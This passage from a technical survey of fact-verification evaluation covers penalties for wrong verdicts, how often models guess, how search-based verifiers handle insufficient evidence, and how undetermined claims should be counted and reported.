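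This rule gives no points for an NEI verdict, even if the gold label is NEI. If a benchmark gave 1 point for a correct NEI verdict, the expected score for answering NEI would be n, the probability that the gold label is NEI, and the threshold for a definite verdict would rise to (λ + n)/(1 + λ). If λ is 3 and n is 0.20, the threshold is 0.80.

The penalty discourages verdicts that are likely to be wrong, but a system can still guess without evidence when the guess is likely to be right. So few of the claims that PolitiFact checks are correct that a system could answer "refuted" to all of them without searching and still meet a threshold of 0.75. To prevent this, a benchmark has to compare the verdict with y(c, E), the correct label for the evidence the system found, which usually requires someone to read that evidence.

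A system also needs a reasonable estimate of its own confidence, and its wording is a poor guide. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how language models answer questions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. A system that abstained whenever it would have hedged would still get about 40% of its remaining answers wrong. With a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only if that share is below 25%. The study looked at hedges that models volunteered, and asking for a probability might work better, provided someone checks it against known answers.

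### Who chooses the penalty

Choosing λ means judging how many right verdicts make up for one wrong one. A newsroom that publishes verdicts automatically should probably set it high, because a false "refuted" could damage someone's reputation. If the system only sorts claims for human fact-checkers, a wrong guess wastes a few minutes and λ can be low. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) similarly distinguishes factual questions, where it thinks a model should never make things up, from coding, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful.

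No single value of λ suits everyone, but whoever runs the test should choose it in advance. A developer who picks λ after seeing the results can pick the value that makes their system look best. The system should also be given the value, because it determines how much confidence an answer requires. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence level in the instructions.

Penalties can also make abstention too attractive. A system that abstains on every claim scores zero, which may be better than most of its competitors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) calculate that on *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis that uses a penalty of 1, a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth of 36. None of the real models came close to this, and the most cautious one still attempted 42% of the questions. A verifier could easily abstain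 on every claim, though, because NEI is one of its ordinary labels.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience asks difficult questions in fields such as law, medicine and software engineering. Models get no documents or search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. Jackson and colleagues define the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or only partly answered. This rate measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly.

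The rate varies widely between leading models. In November 2026, it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model can therefore be capable without guessing heavily.

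But a low rate doesn't make a model useful. For an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed a lowest rate of 1%, for a model with only about a billion parameters. Argon also has a lower share of correct answers than Carbon, 48% compared with 58%. Which of them is better depends on the penalty. The table gives each model's score per 100 questions. The scores for a penalty of 1 are published, and the others are estimated from the published figures.

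| Model | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Opus ranks first when wrong answers carry no penalty, Carbon ranks first at penalties of 1 and 3, and Argon overtakes Carbon at roughly 4. The comparison is a little unfair to Opus at high penalties, because it assumes that the models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty. A model told that each mistake loses nine points might decline to answer more often.

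*Intelligence Benchmarking* describes how Artificial Analysis ranks models overall. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total, and how often the model avoids a wrong guess when it does not know the answer counts for 5%. This weighting indirectly sets a penalty for wrong guesses, which differs between models. If A is a model's accuracy and H its hallucination rate, one more guess raises the combined score only if the model's confidence is above 1/(3 − 2A − H). This threshold is about 0.58 for Carbon and 0.84 for Opus. Evaluators who average two scores may not realise that they have set different thresholds for different models.

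The rates are comparable only within one version of the test. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon's rate as 15%. A month later it was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's rate went from 51% to 50%. In between, Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced many of the questions and corrected ambiguous ones, which probably accounts for most of the change.

AA-Omniscience also tests factual recall, which is a different task from judging retrieved evidence. A model taking the test has to detect when it lacks a fact, while a verifier given the council minutes has to detect that a relevant and trustworthy document doesn't settle the claim. A model could be good at one and bad at the other, so Argon's 4% does not predict how often it would answer "supported" after reading the minutes. Measuring that would require giving it documents that people had confirmed to be inconclusive.

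## What verifiers do when web search does not settle a claim

In the open-book setting, a verifier collects its own evidence by searching. Its queries affect which pages it sees, and whatever it has collected when it stops becomes the evidence set E for its verdict. If E does not settle the claim, the verdict should be NEI, but systems often give a different one.

### From query to verdict

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, describe a typical search procedure. Their model receives a claim and its date, then works through a loop:

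1. Review the evidence so far and decide what is missing.
2. Send a query to Google, which returns titles and snippets, or open one page, which a second model summarises.
3. Return to step 1, or stop.
4. After stopping, answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or NEI, with a short explanation.

The model can make up to 30 searches and page visits for each claim. The software hides fact-checking sites, pages newer than the claim and pages without a clear date.

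Suppose the claim is that Tolland Bridge closed to all traffic on 12 May, and the first query returns the April council minutes, which give no date for the closure. A careful verifier would search for the date, but this can go wrong in several ways. The summary of the minutes might leave out the words "date to follow". The verifier might mistake the minutes for support and stop searching. It might find the road log for another Tolland Bridge, or find nothing and conclude that the bridge stayed open.

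Schlichtkrull and colleagues checked the top four systems in the 2024 AVeriTeC competition for faulty summaries. They read 20 outputs from each system, chosen from those that an automatic check had failed to confirm. The winner copied its answers from web pages, so all 20 matched their sources. For the other three systems, 19, 17 and 12 outputs matched. Most of the mismatches came from mistakes such as taking a passage out of context.

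Pages about the wrong subject may be harder to catch. *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) analysed 250 errors by a system that searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Failed retrieval was the most common cause, usually because the system had found a page about something else with a similar name. The system was most overconfident in these cases and least confident when the evidence was insufficient or ambiguous.

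Their system answers "uncertain" if it estimates that its verdict has less than a 60% chance of being right. This rule helps when the evidence is ambiguous, but not when a log matches the claim perfectly and describes the wrong bridge. It also gives the same label to claims that the evidence leaves open and claims that the evidence settles but the model has difficulty judging. Most of the 250 errors were "uncertain" verdicts on claims that had a definite gold label. Dixit and Pandey deliberately sampled errors across a range of confidence levels, so their counts are only a rough guide to how common each kind is.

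### What a search brings back

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built the DRUID dataset from real search results. They searched Google and Bing for 1,329 claims, most of them from fact-checking sites, and used a ranking model to choose passages from up to four pages per claim. They also included the fact-checkers' summaries. Two people labelled each of the 5,490 passages. The examples in the table are invented.

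| DRUID label | Example for the Tolland Bridge claim |
|---|---|
| Supports | A road log that records the closure |
| Insufficient, leaning towards support | The April minutes, with no date for the closure |
| Insufficient, neutral | "The bridge carries 9,000 vehicles a day." |
| Insufficient, contradictory | A forum thread where one person reports a closure and another doubts it |
| Insufficient, leaning towards refutation | A May bus timetable that still lists the route over the bridge |
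| Refutes | A news report that cars crossed all day |

About half of the retrieved passages had no clear stance or were not enough to settle the claim. The searches could return pages published after the claim, including fact-checks of it, so a system checking a new claim would probably get worse results. The ranking model also tended to choose passages that just repeated the claim, so the researchers filtered out sentences nearly identical to it.

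The graded labels could help a verifier decide what to do next. With only three labels, the council minutes and the traffic count are both labeled NEI, but the minutes are a much better lead. For 451 claims (34%), at least one passage supported the claim and another refuted it. A verifier that stops at the first clear passage would therefore often give a verdict that depends on the order of the search results.

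Hagström and colleagues also measured how much a passage changes the probabilities a model assigns to "true", "false" and "none". They divided each increase by the largest possible increase and each decrease by the largest possible decrease, then averaged the three results, counting changes in the wrong direction as negative. Suppose a passage refutes a claim, and the probability of "false" rises from 0.20 to 0.60 while "true" falls from 0.50 to 0.25 and "none" from 0.30 to 0.15. Each change is half the largest possible, so the score is 0.5.

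They tested two small models that are now obsolete, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. On artificial datasets, refuting passages often pushed the models' answers in the wrong direction, but this rarely happened with the real passages in DRUID. Both models followed refuting passages more closely when the passages came from fact-checking sites. These results cover only passages that settle the claim, so they don't show whether the models would recognise the other half of the passages as insufficient.

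### "Refuted" as the default answer

The 2024 AVeriTeC raters found the evidence insufficient in 68 samples. Systems had labeled 60.3% of these "refuted" and only 22.1% "not enough information". The published percentages also include how often the raters agreed with each verdict.

| System's verdict | Samples | Raters chose the same verdict | Raters found the evidence insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
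| Supported | 76 | 60 (79%) | 8 (11%) |
| Refuted | 157 | 88 (56%) | 41 (26%) |
| Conflicting evidence | 24 | 10 (42%) | 4 (17%) |
| NEI | 21 | 15 (71%) | 15 (71%) |

When a system answered "refuted", a person reading the same evidence agreed in only 60.3% of 68 cases. With a sample this small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 48% to 71%. The cases also came from a mix of weak and strong systems.

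Scoring rules that reward guessing probably explain some of this. Another possible reason is that models lean towards "false" before they read any evidence. In DRUID, 58% of the supporting passages were paired with claims that Llama had judged false without evidence.

A system may also treat a failed search as evidence against the claim. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in a system that searches within research papers instead of the web. The system checks studies that estimate a policy's effect by comparing changes in a group the policy affected with changes in a group it did not. For each of 11 points, such as whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand, it searches the paper for evidence and rates the risk of a problem as low, medium or high. If it finds nothing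 relevant, it answers "unknown".

The researchers designed the system for climate policy but tested it on general economics papers. Two annotators rated five of these papers on all 11 points, 55 ratings in total. The system found nothing relevant for 22 of the 55 and answered "unknown" each time. For another 22, it found only weakly relevant passages, and it rated 20 of these as high risk. The annotators rated only two of the 55 as high risk.

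The system therefore abstained when a search found nothing, but usually gave a harsh verdict when it found a near-miss. This was partly because the prompt included an instruction to rate missing evidence as high risk. When the researchers changed those 20 ratings to medium, the number matching the annotators' ratings rose from 8 to 25 of the 33 ratings the system had completed. But a system that always answered "medium" would have matched 26, so this is weak evidence that the correction would work on other papers.

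### Search results make models more willing to answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem in question answering. It defines documents as sufficient for a question if they support some plausible answer. The answer does not have to be true, so sufficiency, like y(c, E), depends on the documents and not on the world. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for determining which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the document adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Documents that contradict each other are usually insufficient, whereas AVeriTeC gives them a separate label.

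The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether documents were sufficient, and it was right on 93% of 115 difficult examples that people had labelled. They then applied it to three sets of questions. When the documents were insufficient, leading models of the time still answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly. Otherwise, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained.

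Some of the correct answers came from the models' training, and some were lucky guesses. Joren and colleagues point out that a guess on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right. Luck should matter at least as much in fact verification, since checking a claim is in effect answering a yes-or-no question. A verdict that is right by luck also comes with citations that don't support it.

Models also abstained less when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions when it had no documents and 52% when it had them. For GPT-4o, the share fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some decline is desirable, because the documents settled many of the questions. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any documents at all may make a model more confident.

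Wang and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4, a newer model, partly fit this explanation. They tested the model on several datasets with and without its own web search. The table gives its precision and recall for NEI.

| Dataset | Recall without search | Recall with search | Precision without search | Precision with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 23% | 20% | 10% | 47% |
| ClaimPlus (recent news claims) | 47% | 37% | 18% | 72% |
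| Climate-FEVER (climate claims) | 19% | 6% | 42% | 37% |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 60% | 46% | 78% | 79% |

Recall fell on all four datasets. Search did the clearest harm on HealthFC, where medical experts found the evidence inconclusive for 423 of 750 claims. It lowered GPT-5.4's overall accuracy there from 61.5% to 55.9%, perhaps because many websites confidently promote unproven treatments. On AVeriTeC, search raised accuracy from 53.4% to 77.0% and made the model's NEI verdicts much more reliable.

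Some of the lost recall may not be error, because Climate-FEVER's labels depend on five Wikipedia passages per claim, and the web may settle claims that those passages leave open. The block on fact-checking sites did not apply to GPT-5.4's own search, and the model may have found published fact-checks for ClaimPlus, since it identified every supported claim there with no false alarms. GPT-5.4 is also no longer OpenAI's strongest model.

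To decide when a model should abstain, Joren and colleagues combined its own confidence with a second model's judgment of whether the documents were sufficient. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10%. They rejected the simpler rule of abstaining whenever the second model judges the documents insufficient, because it would discard many correct answers. That rule is probably better for fact verification, where a verdict is supposed to follow from the evidence.

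### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Small models can be very good at abstaining when an answer is missing. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on the same questions with different sets of five passages. In one version, a search engine had ranked the passages highly, but none contained the answer. In another, a program had changed the answer in one passage, for example by replacing the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer, when the other four passages mentioned neither.

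| Instruction or check | Answered despite a misleading passage | Abstained on questions it could answer, given good passages |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 58.2% | 0.2% |
| Also abstain if they are insufficient | 41.6% | 0% (by definition) |
| Also reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 5.3% |
| Compare the answer with the model's memory | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Check the passages against the model's memory | 14.0% | 31.0% |

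Models told to abstain if the passages were insufficient answered at most 1% of the time when the answer was missing. When given a misleading passage, they answered 41.6% of the time. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct.

The near-perfect abstention is very different from the AVeriTeC results. One likely reason is that a model can't easily name a singer if no passage mentions one, but it can always answer "refuted". The required format also offered a choice between "answer" and "abstain", so even the models without special instructions had a reminder that they could abstain.

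Setiawan counts every answer based on a misleading passage as a failure. But the prompt told the models to use only the passages, and a model that answered "Anne Archer" had usually read them correctly. The models were also unlikely to spot the changed name from memory, since they answered only 12% of these questions correctly without any passages. That low score helps explain why the memory checks discarded so many good answers.

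When a verifier searching the web finds a doubtful passage, it is better to look for a second source. Other pages would probably name Tami Lynn. Setiawan also suggests a second, independent search but did not test one.

### Training a model when to stop

Wang and colleagues tried to train a model to make these decisions. They first taught Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate a larger model's successful searches. GPT-5.1 reviewed the larger model's steps without seeing the gold label. It rewrote weak reasoning and sent the model back to search further if it had stopped too early. The researchers kept 4,361 searches that reached the gold label after more than three queries or page visits.

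In the second stage, Qwen checked each claim eight times and received a reward for each attempt:

- 1 point if the verdict matched the gold label
- up to 0.15 for an efficient search
- 0.05 for correct formatting

The efficiency bonus requires at least four searches or page visits, so the model cannot earn it by giving up immediately. No attempt receives the bonus unless at least one of the eight meets this minimum and gives the right verdict. The bonus halves for every two steps beyond the shortest such attempt. If that attempt took five steps, one that took nine receives a quarter of the bonus. To keep the model from ignoring rare labels, the researchers also multiplied the training signal by 1.5 for claims with a gold label of NEI and by 1.2 for those with conflicting evidence.

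The main reward has the same flaw as accuracy, since it gives a point for correctly guessing "refuted" even if the search found nothing decisive. The extra weight for NEI does not fix this, because it applies only when the gold label is NEI. Searches probably often miss the deciding evidence, since the software hides undated pages that AVeriTeC's annotators could use.

The trained model, OpenFC, had the highest average accuracy across six datasets, at 70.4%, compared with 65.0% for GPT-5.4 with search. The next table covers the 500 development claims in AVeriTeC, 35 of which have the gold label NEI. The published precision and recall imply roughly how often each system answered NEI.

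| System | Accuracy | NEI answers | Matching the gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with its own search | 77.0% | 15 | 7 |
| OpenFC | 75.4% | 7 | 4 |
| MiroThink | 72.6% | 24 | 4 |
| OpenFC after the first stage only | 66.2% | 47 | 4 |
| DEFAME | 60.0% | 125 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 57.8% | 73 | 8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 55.6% | 19 | 4 |
| ClaimCheck | 47.4% | 214 | 20 |

MiroThink and Tongyi DeepResearch are general search agents, while DEFAME and ClaimCheck are fact-checking systems that ran on GPT-5.1. The three most accurate systems all answered NEI less often than it appears in the gold labels. Reinforcement learning, the second stage of OpenFC's training, cut the model's NEI answers from about 47 to 7 without increasing the number that matched the gold labels. OpenFC recognised only 11.43% of NEI claims. Some of the NEI answers it stopped giving may have been correct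 for the evidence it had found, but confirming this would require reading that evidence.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning without the extra weights or the efficiency bonus. Accuracy on AVeriTeC rose from 66.2% to 71.6%, but macro-F1 fell from 46.5 to 37.8, as expected if the model had stopped predicting the rare labels. The full method raised macro-F1 to 52.2, so the weights and bonus together helped, although each version was trained only once.

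Results for the rare labels varied between datasets. From the end of the first stage to the end of training, NEI recall rose from 26% to 40% on HealthFC but fell from 11% to 6% on Climate-FEVER. Recall for conflicting evidence rose from 24% to 68% on QuanTemp++, which supplied most of the training examples for that label. It hardly changed on AVeriTeC, where OpenFC found 10 of the 38 claims with that label. The model may have learned how QuanTemp++ assigns the label more than how to recognise conflicting evidence in general.

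The NEI training examples came only from AVeriTeC. The first stage used 282 of them, the same as the number of NEI claims in AVeriTeC's training data, so the larger model apparently reached the right verdict on every one. Surprisingly, the model that learned from these searches recognised only about 4 of the 35 NEI claims in the test. The larger model's success might be explained by repeated attempts at each claim.

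Reinforcement learning took 4.5 days on eight A100 graphics cards, or 864 card-hours, plus the cost of GPT-5.1's reviews. The finished model averages about nine searches and page visits per claim, compared with 17 for MiroThink.

### Abstaining when the evidence was there

Verifiers can also abstain when relevant evidence exists. In the study of economics papers, both annotators found relevant evidence for 19 of the 22 ratings on which the system abstained, and at least one found some for 21. The system therefore almost always answered "unknown" because its search had failed. It looked for sections that shared words with its query and could read figures only through their captions, so it could easily miss evidence that a person would find.

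Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the model each paper in full, without a search step. The model could still answer "unknown" but did so for only one of 275 ratings, compared with 39% for the version that searched. People had rated only five of the papers, so it is unclear which version was more often right. A web verifier can't use this approach because it can't read the whole web.

ClaimCheck may have a similar problem. It answered NEI for 214 AVeriTeC claims, but about 194 of them had a different gold label, so the annotators had found evidence that ClaimCheck either missed or misread.

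A verifier can reduce the risk of giving up too early by trying different queries. On QuanTemp++, 8.27% of OpenFC's searches after the first training stage were exact repeats of earlier ones. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 0.19%, even though the reward did not directly penalise repetition. An NEI verdict is better evidence that the web does not settle a claim when it follows varied searches rather than repeats of the same one.

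## Counting and reporting undetermined claims

Some claims will stay undetermined however well a system searches, because the evidence it obtained does not settle them. Anyone who scores a model by its claims has to decide how to count these, and that decision can change which model scores higher.

Suppose an evaluator checks 100 claims from each of two language models. The numbers are invented.

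| | Supported | Refuted | Undetermined | Score without the undetermined claims | Score with them as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 10 | 20 | 87.5% (70 of 80) | 70% |
| Model B | 60 | 4 | 36 | 93.75% (60 of 64) | 60% |

B scores higher if the evaluator drops the undetermined claims, and A scores higher if the evaluator counts them as errors. Each rule amounts to assuming a value for w, the share of undetermined claims that are true. Counting them as errors sets w to zero. Dropping them gives the same score as setting w to the share of settled claims that are true, which is 87.5% for A and 93.75% for B.

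If a fraction w of each model's undetermined claims is true, A has 70 + 20w true claims and B has 60 + 36w. B has more true claims than A when w is above 10/16, or 0.625.

### How factuality graders count them

Most automatic graders of language models' answers count undetermined claims as errors. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split biographies into short statements and scored each biography by the share that Wikipedia supports. Its annotators had no label for undetermined facts, so "not supported" covered both facts that Wikipedia contradicted and facts it did not mention. The researchers examined 30 "not supported" facts from one system. For seven, the problem was usually that Wikipedia did not mention the fact but would have if it were true. Another three were annotation errors, typically because the fact was missing from the person's own page. For example, a newspaper's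 page named a staff member whose own page did not mention the job.

Annotators could also mark a fact as irrelevant, but the published percentages imply that irrelevant facts stayed in the total. PerplexityAI, which often copied irrelevant search results, scored 71.5% and would have scored about 85% without the irrelevant facts. Refusals did not count toward the score.

SAFE, a later grader that searches Google, labels each statement supported, irrelevant or unsupported (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). Its precision is S/(S + N), where S is the number of supported statements and N the number of unsupported ones (*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, 2025). This excludes irrelevant statements but counts undetermined ones as errors. In an example from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), SAFE rejected the statement that the actor Antonio Gasalla had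 appeared in numerous plays because the search snippets did not show it, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page do.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, distinguish contradicted claims from inconclusive ones but score both as "unsupported" because contradictions are rare. They had three people check 320 claims against search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and were inconclusive for 135, so nearly all the "unsupported" claims were undetermined. The score would be 55% if inconclusive claims counted as errors and 95% if they were excluded.

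Many later graders have kept this rule. *OpenFActScore* (2025) uses the original FActScore formula with open models, and *TriQua* (2026) treats neutral evidence like a contradiction. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the grader. A stronger grader will misread evidence less often, but it must still label a true claim "unsupported" if the search found nothing.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) is stricter still, counting a whole response as inaccurate if even one claim lacks support in the supplied document. If each response contains 30 claims and each claim has an independent 2% chance of lacking support, about 45% of responses will fail. The rule is defensible here because the test measures whether a model keeps to the document, so an unsupported claim is a failure even if it is true, but it would be a poor rule for answers to open questions.

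Some evaluators separate the categories. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) gives separate rates for supported, unsupported, contradicted and overstated claims. It also combines unsupported and contradicted claims into a "hallucination rate", but readers can still see the rate for each.

*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the label "undecidable" and gives it half the weight of an unsupported claim in its hallucination score. Half weight would put model A at 80% and model B at 78%. But the paper's main comparison of models uses the share of supported claims, so an undecidable claim lowers a model's result as much as an unsupported one. Llama 3.1 405B had the most undecidable claims on the hardest prompts and came last of four models there, even though it had a lower share of unsupported claims than Llama 3.1 70B.

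The researchers attribute this to the larger model's tendency to use words such as "solid" and "well-known". It called a book on the Debian operating system a solid foundation for learning the basics, and the grader found that claim undecidable. The smaller model called the same book a guide to the basics, which the grader accepted. An automatic classifier judged 9.4% of the larger model's claims subjective, compared with 7.5% of the smaller one's. That difference is large enough to account for the 1.5-point gap between their scores on the hardest prompts. Opinions like this are better left out of the total, since searching cannot settle them.

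### How many undetermined claims are true

The best evidence about w comes from human review of claims that an automatic system left undecided. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had two annotators review 570 such claims, and 57% turned out to be factual. The share ranged from 51% for Llama 3.1 405B to 68% for GPT-4o. In the example, B overtakes A at 62.5%, which is within this range.

In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) checked 661 claims from ChatGPT answers, which they had mostly selected because they were likely to contain errors. Automatically collected evidence was enough for 439 claims. Annotators searched by hand for evidence on the other 222 and found that 125 were true and 76 were false, while 21 remained undetermined. Of the 201 claims that this search settled, 62% were true. The published totals imply that about 81% of the first 439 were true.

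Dropping the 222 claims would have given a score of about 81%, and counting them as errors would have given about 52%. After the manual search, the score was between 71% and 76%, so the first rule was about 5 to 10 points too high and the second about 19 to 24 points too low. Undetermined claims are less often true than settled ones, probably because a search usually finds support for a true claim more easily than it finds a contradiction of a false one. These models are obsolete, and w depends on the search as well as the model, so evaluators should measure it again for each test.

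Dropping cases from a score can also reward a model for answering less. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retested KnowRL, a training method that rewards a model for declining questions it would get wrong. The score counted only the questions the model answered. On a set of 500 factual questions, the share it declined rose from 10% before training to 93% after. Its score rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, although its correct answers fell from nine to two.

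Another model in the study gave mostly one-word answers to open-ended instructions. Its precision was 10% when an answer with no checkable claims scored zero, and 78% when the researchers excluded such answers.

### Bounds that need no guess

An evaluator who doesn't know w can report a range. Let S, R and U be the numbers of supported, refuted and undetermined claims, and let n be their total. If every undetermined claim is false, S claims are true. If every one is true, S + U are. The share of true claims therefore lies between

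S/n and (S + U)/n.

Accuracy is between 70% and 90% for model A and between 60% and 96% for model B. The ranges overlap, so these results don't show which model is more accurate. The width of each range is U/n, the share of claims that the search did not settle.

The bounds assume that every supported claim is true and every refuted claim is false. These labels can be wrong if the verifier misreads the evidence or the evidence is misleading. If 5 of A's 70 supported claims are false, its range should start at 65%. The bounds also leave out sampling error. With 100 claims, that error is roughly nine points on either side of A's 70%, and probably more, because claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

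Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, report ranges of this kind. A model wrote five answers to a question about each of 400 videos, and several verifiers each picked the answer they rated highest. The researchers did not know whether a few of the answers were correct, so they gave accuracy as bounds:

- 53.25% to 53.50% for the verifier Qwen3-VL-32B
- 47.79% to 48.54% for InternVL3.5-38B

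Qwen leads by 5.46 points if all the unknown answers are wrong and by 4.96 if all are right. If Qwen's unknown answers are all wrong and the other model's are all right, Qwen still leads by 4.71 points. The ranking holds in every case because so few answers were unknown. For the 320 claims that people checked for VeriScore, the same formula gives a range of 55% to 97%, which is too wide to rank most models.

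Checking a random sample of the undetermined claims more thoroughly can narrow a wide range. Suppose a larger test of model B has the same proportions, and a person settles 100 of the sampled claims and finds 57 true. Then w is 0.57, give or take 0.10, and B's score is about 80.5%, give or take 3.5 points. The score is less uncertain than w because w affects only 36% of the claims.

### Correcting for the verifier's errors

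The number of undetermined claims is uncertain because verifiers accept some insufficient evidence and reject some sufficient evidence. In *Verify with Caution* (2025), two graders had almost the same accuracy but often disagreed about which claims lacked support. On 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims rejected by at least one grader were rejected by both.

If people have checked a sample of the verifier's work, an evaluator can correct the total. Suppose the verifier answers NEI for 80% of claims with insufficient evidence and wrongly does so for 10% of the rest. Call these rates a and b, and let π be the true share of claims with insufficient evidence. The share r that the verifier labels NEI is then

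r = aπ + b(1 − π), so π = (r − b)/(a − b).

If a verifier catches 80% of the claims that have insufficient evidence, wrongly flags 10% of the others, and labels 30% of all claims "not enough information" (NEI), the true share of claims with insufficient evidence is (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or about 28.6%. In a set of 1,000 claims, that is 286. The verifier catches 229 of these and wrongly flags 71 of the other 714, for a total of 300 NEI labels.

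| Share labelled NEI | Estimated true share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 36% | 37% |
| 60% | 71% |

The correction is small at 30% because the 57 missed cases and the 71 false alarms nearly cancel out, but it is larger elsewhere. If the same verifier had checked models A and B, the correction would widen the gap between their undetermined shares from 16 points to 23. The formula doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. Correcting the supported and refuted totals as well requires a table of how often the verifier gives each verdict for each correct label.

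The accuracy of the result also depends on how accurately the error rates were measured. If the evaluator measured them on 50 claims of each kind and then ran the verifier on 1,000 new claims, the 95% interval around 28.6% would be about 18% to 39%. A negative result means that the error rates don't fit the new claims.

This can easily happen if the rates come from different retrieval conditions. Suppose the 80% comes from a test in which most cases of insufficient evidence were empty searches, while the live search mostly returns near-misses, and the verifier catches only 40% of those. An observed 30% would then imply a true share of 67%. Differences this large are realistic, since some of the verifiers that Qiu and colleagues trained recognised every placeholder and no near-misses.

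Changing the source of evidence can matter as much. Amatya and colleagues checked biographies with VeriScore twice, once against web search results and once against each person's Wikipedia article. For models that answered at length, precision was about 20 points lower with the Wikipedia article, and their ranking changed. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims the web search results had supported.

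*FactAlign* (2024) reports the opposite for SAFE, where replacing Google with a Wikipedia search made very little difference. It cites correlations between the two versions' counts of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. But counts can rise and fall together even when one version's are consistently lower, so the correlations don't show that the error rates were the same. The Wikipedia search also covered more than the subject's own article.

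In the study by Amatya and colleagues, two authors also labeled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. The untrained model's biographies had an average precision of 35%. If the same rates applied to them, the corrected figure would be 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35, or about 57%. This estimate is rough because these rates change with the proportion of supported claims, so they transfer less well to new data than a and b do. Still, the correction is much larger than any gain from the training methods in the study.

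### A procedure for reporting

Most of this is possible only if the evaluator kept the right records. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Save the evidence the verifier saw for each claim, including the queries, the text of each page and its date. Record pages that failed to load separately from searches that found nothing.
2. Judge each verdict against that evidence. The reader should apply a stated rule for "refuted" and should not see the gold label or the verifier's answer first.
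3. Score retrieval separately, by measuring how often the search finds sufficient evidence for claims that people know to be decidable.
4. Send disputed cases to a second reader, along with a random sample of undisputed ones.
5. State the scope and date of the search, including its languages, blocked sites and limit on queries.

Suppose a system finds only the April council minutes about Tolland Bridge and guesses "refuted", which happens to match the gold label. The guess would raise the system's accuracy score, but under this procedure it would count as two failures, because the search missed the annotators' news report and the minutes do not justify the verifier's verdict.

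Benchmarks handle unresolved disagreement between annotators differently. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang and colleagues had annotators work in pairs, brought in a third person if necessary and discarded cases that remained unresolved. For VeriScore, a claim was labelled "inconclusive" if three annotators gave three different answers. It would be better to report such claims as disputed, because disagreement between annotators does not necessarily mean that the evidence is insufficient. Saving the evidence lets someone revise a label later without repeating the search.

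For benchmarks with an NEI label, Qiu and colleagues add a checklist of six things to report:

1. How the designers constructed the evidence for each NEI example.
2. Which superficial features of the evidence, such as its length, could give the label away.
3. Which hard examples people have checked, with margins of error if there are few.
4. The score for each kind of insufficient evidence, including the worst, alongside any average.
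5. How often the verifier wrongly answers "supported" or "refuted" when the evidence is insufficient.
6. Which model was used and how its developers trained it.

They see the main risk to users as confidently accepting a claim on insufficient evidence, which makes the fifth item especially important. If people act mainly on the claims a verifier accepts, one that labels every doubtful claim "supported" is more dangerous than one that labels half of them "refuted". The checklist omits the scope of the search and the rule for counting undetermined claims, so a test on the open web also needs the five steps.

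### Error rate against share answered

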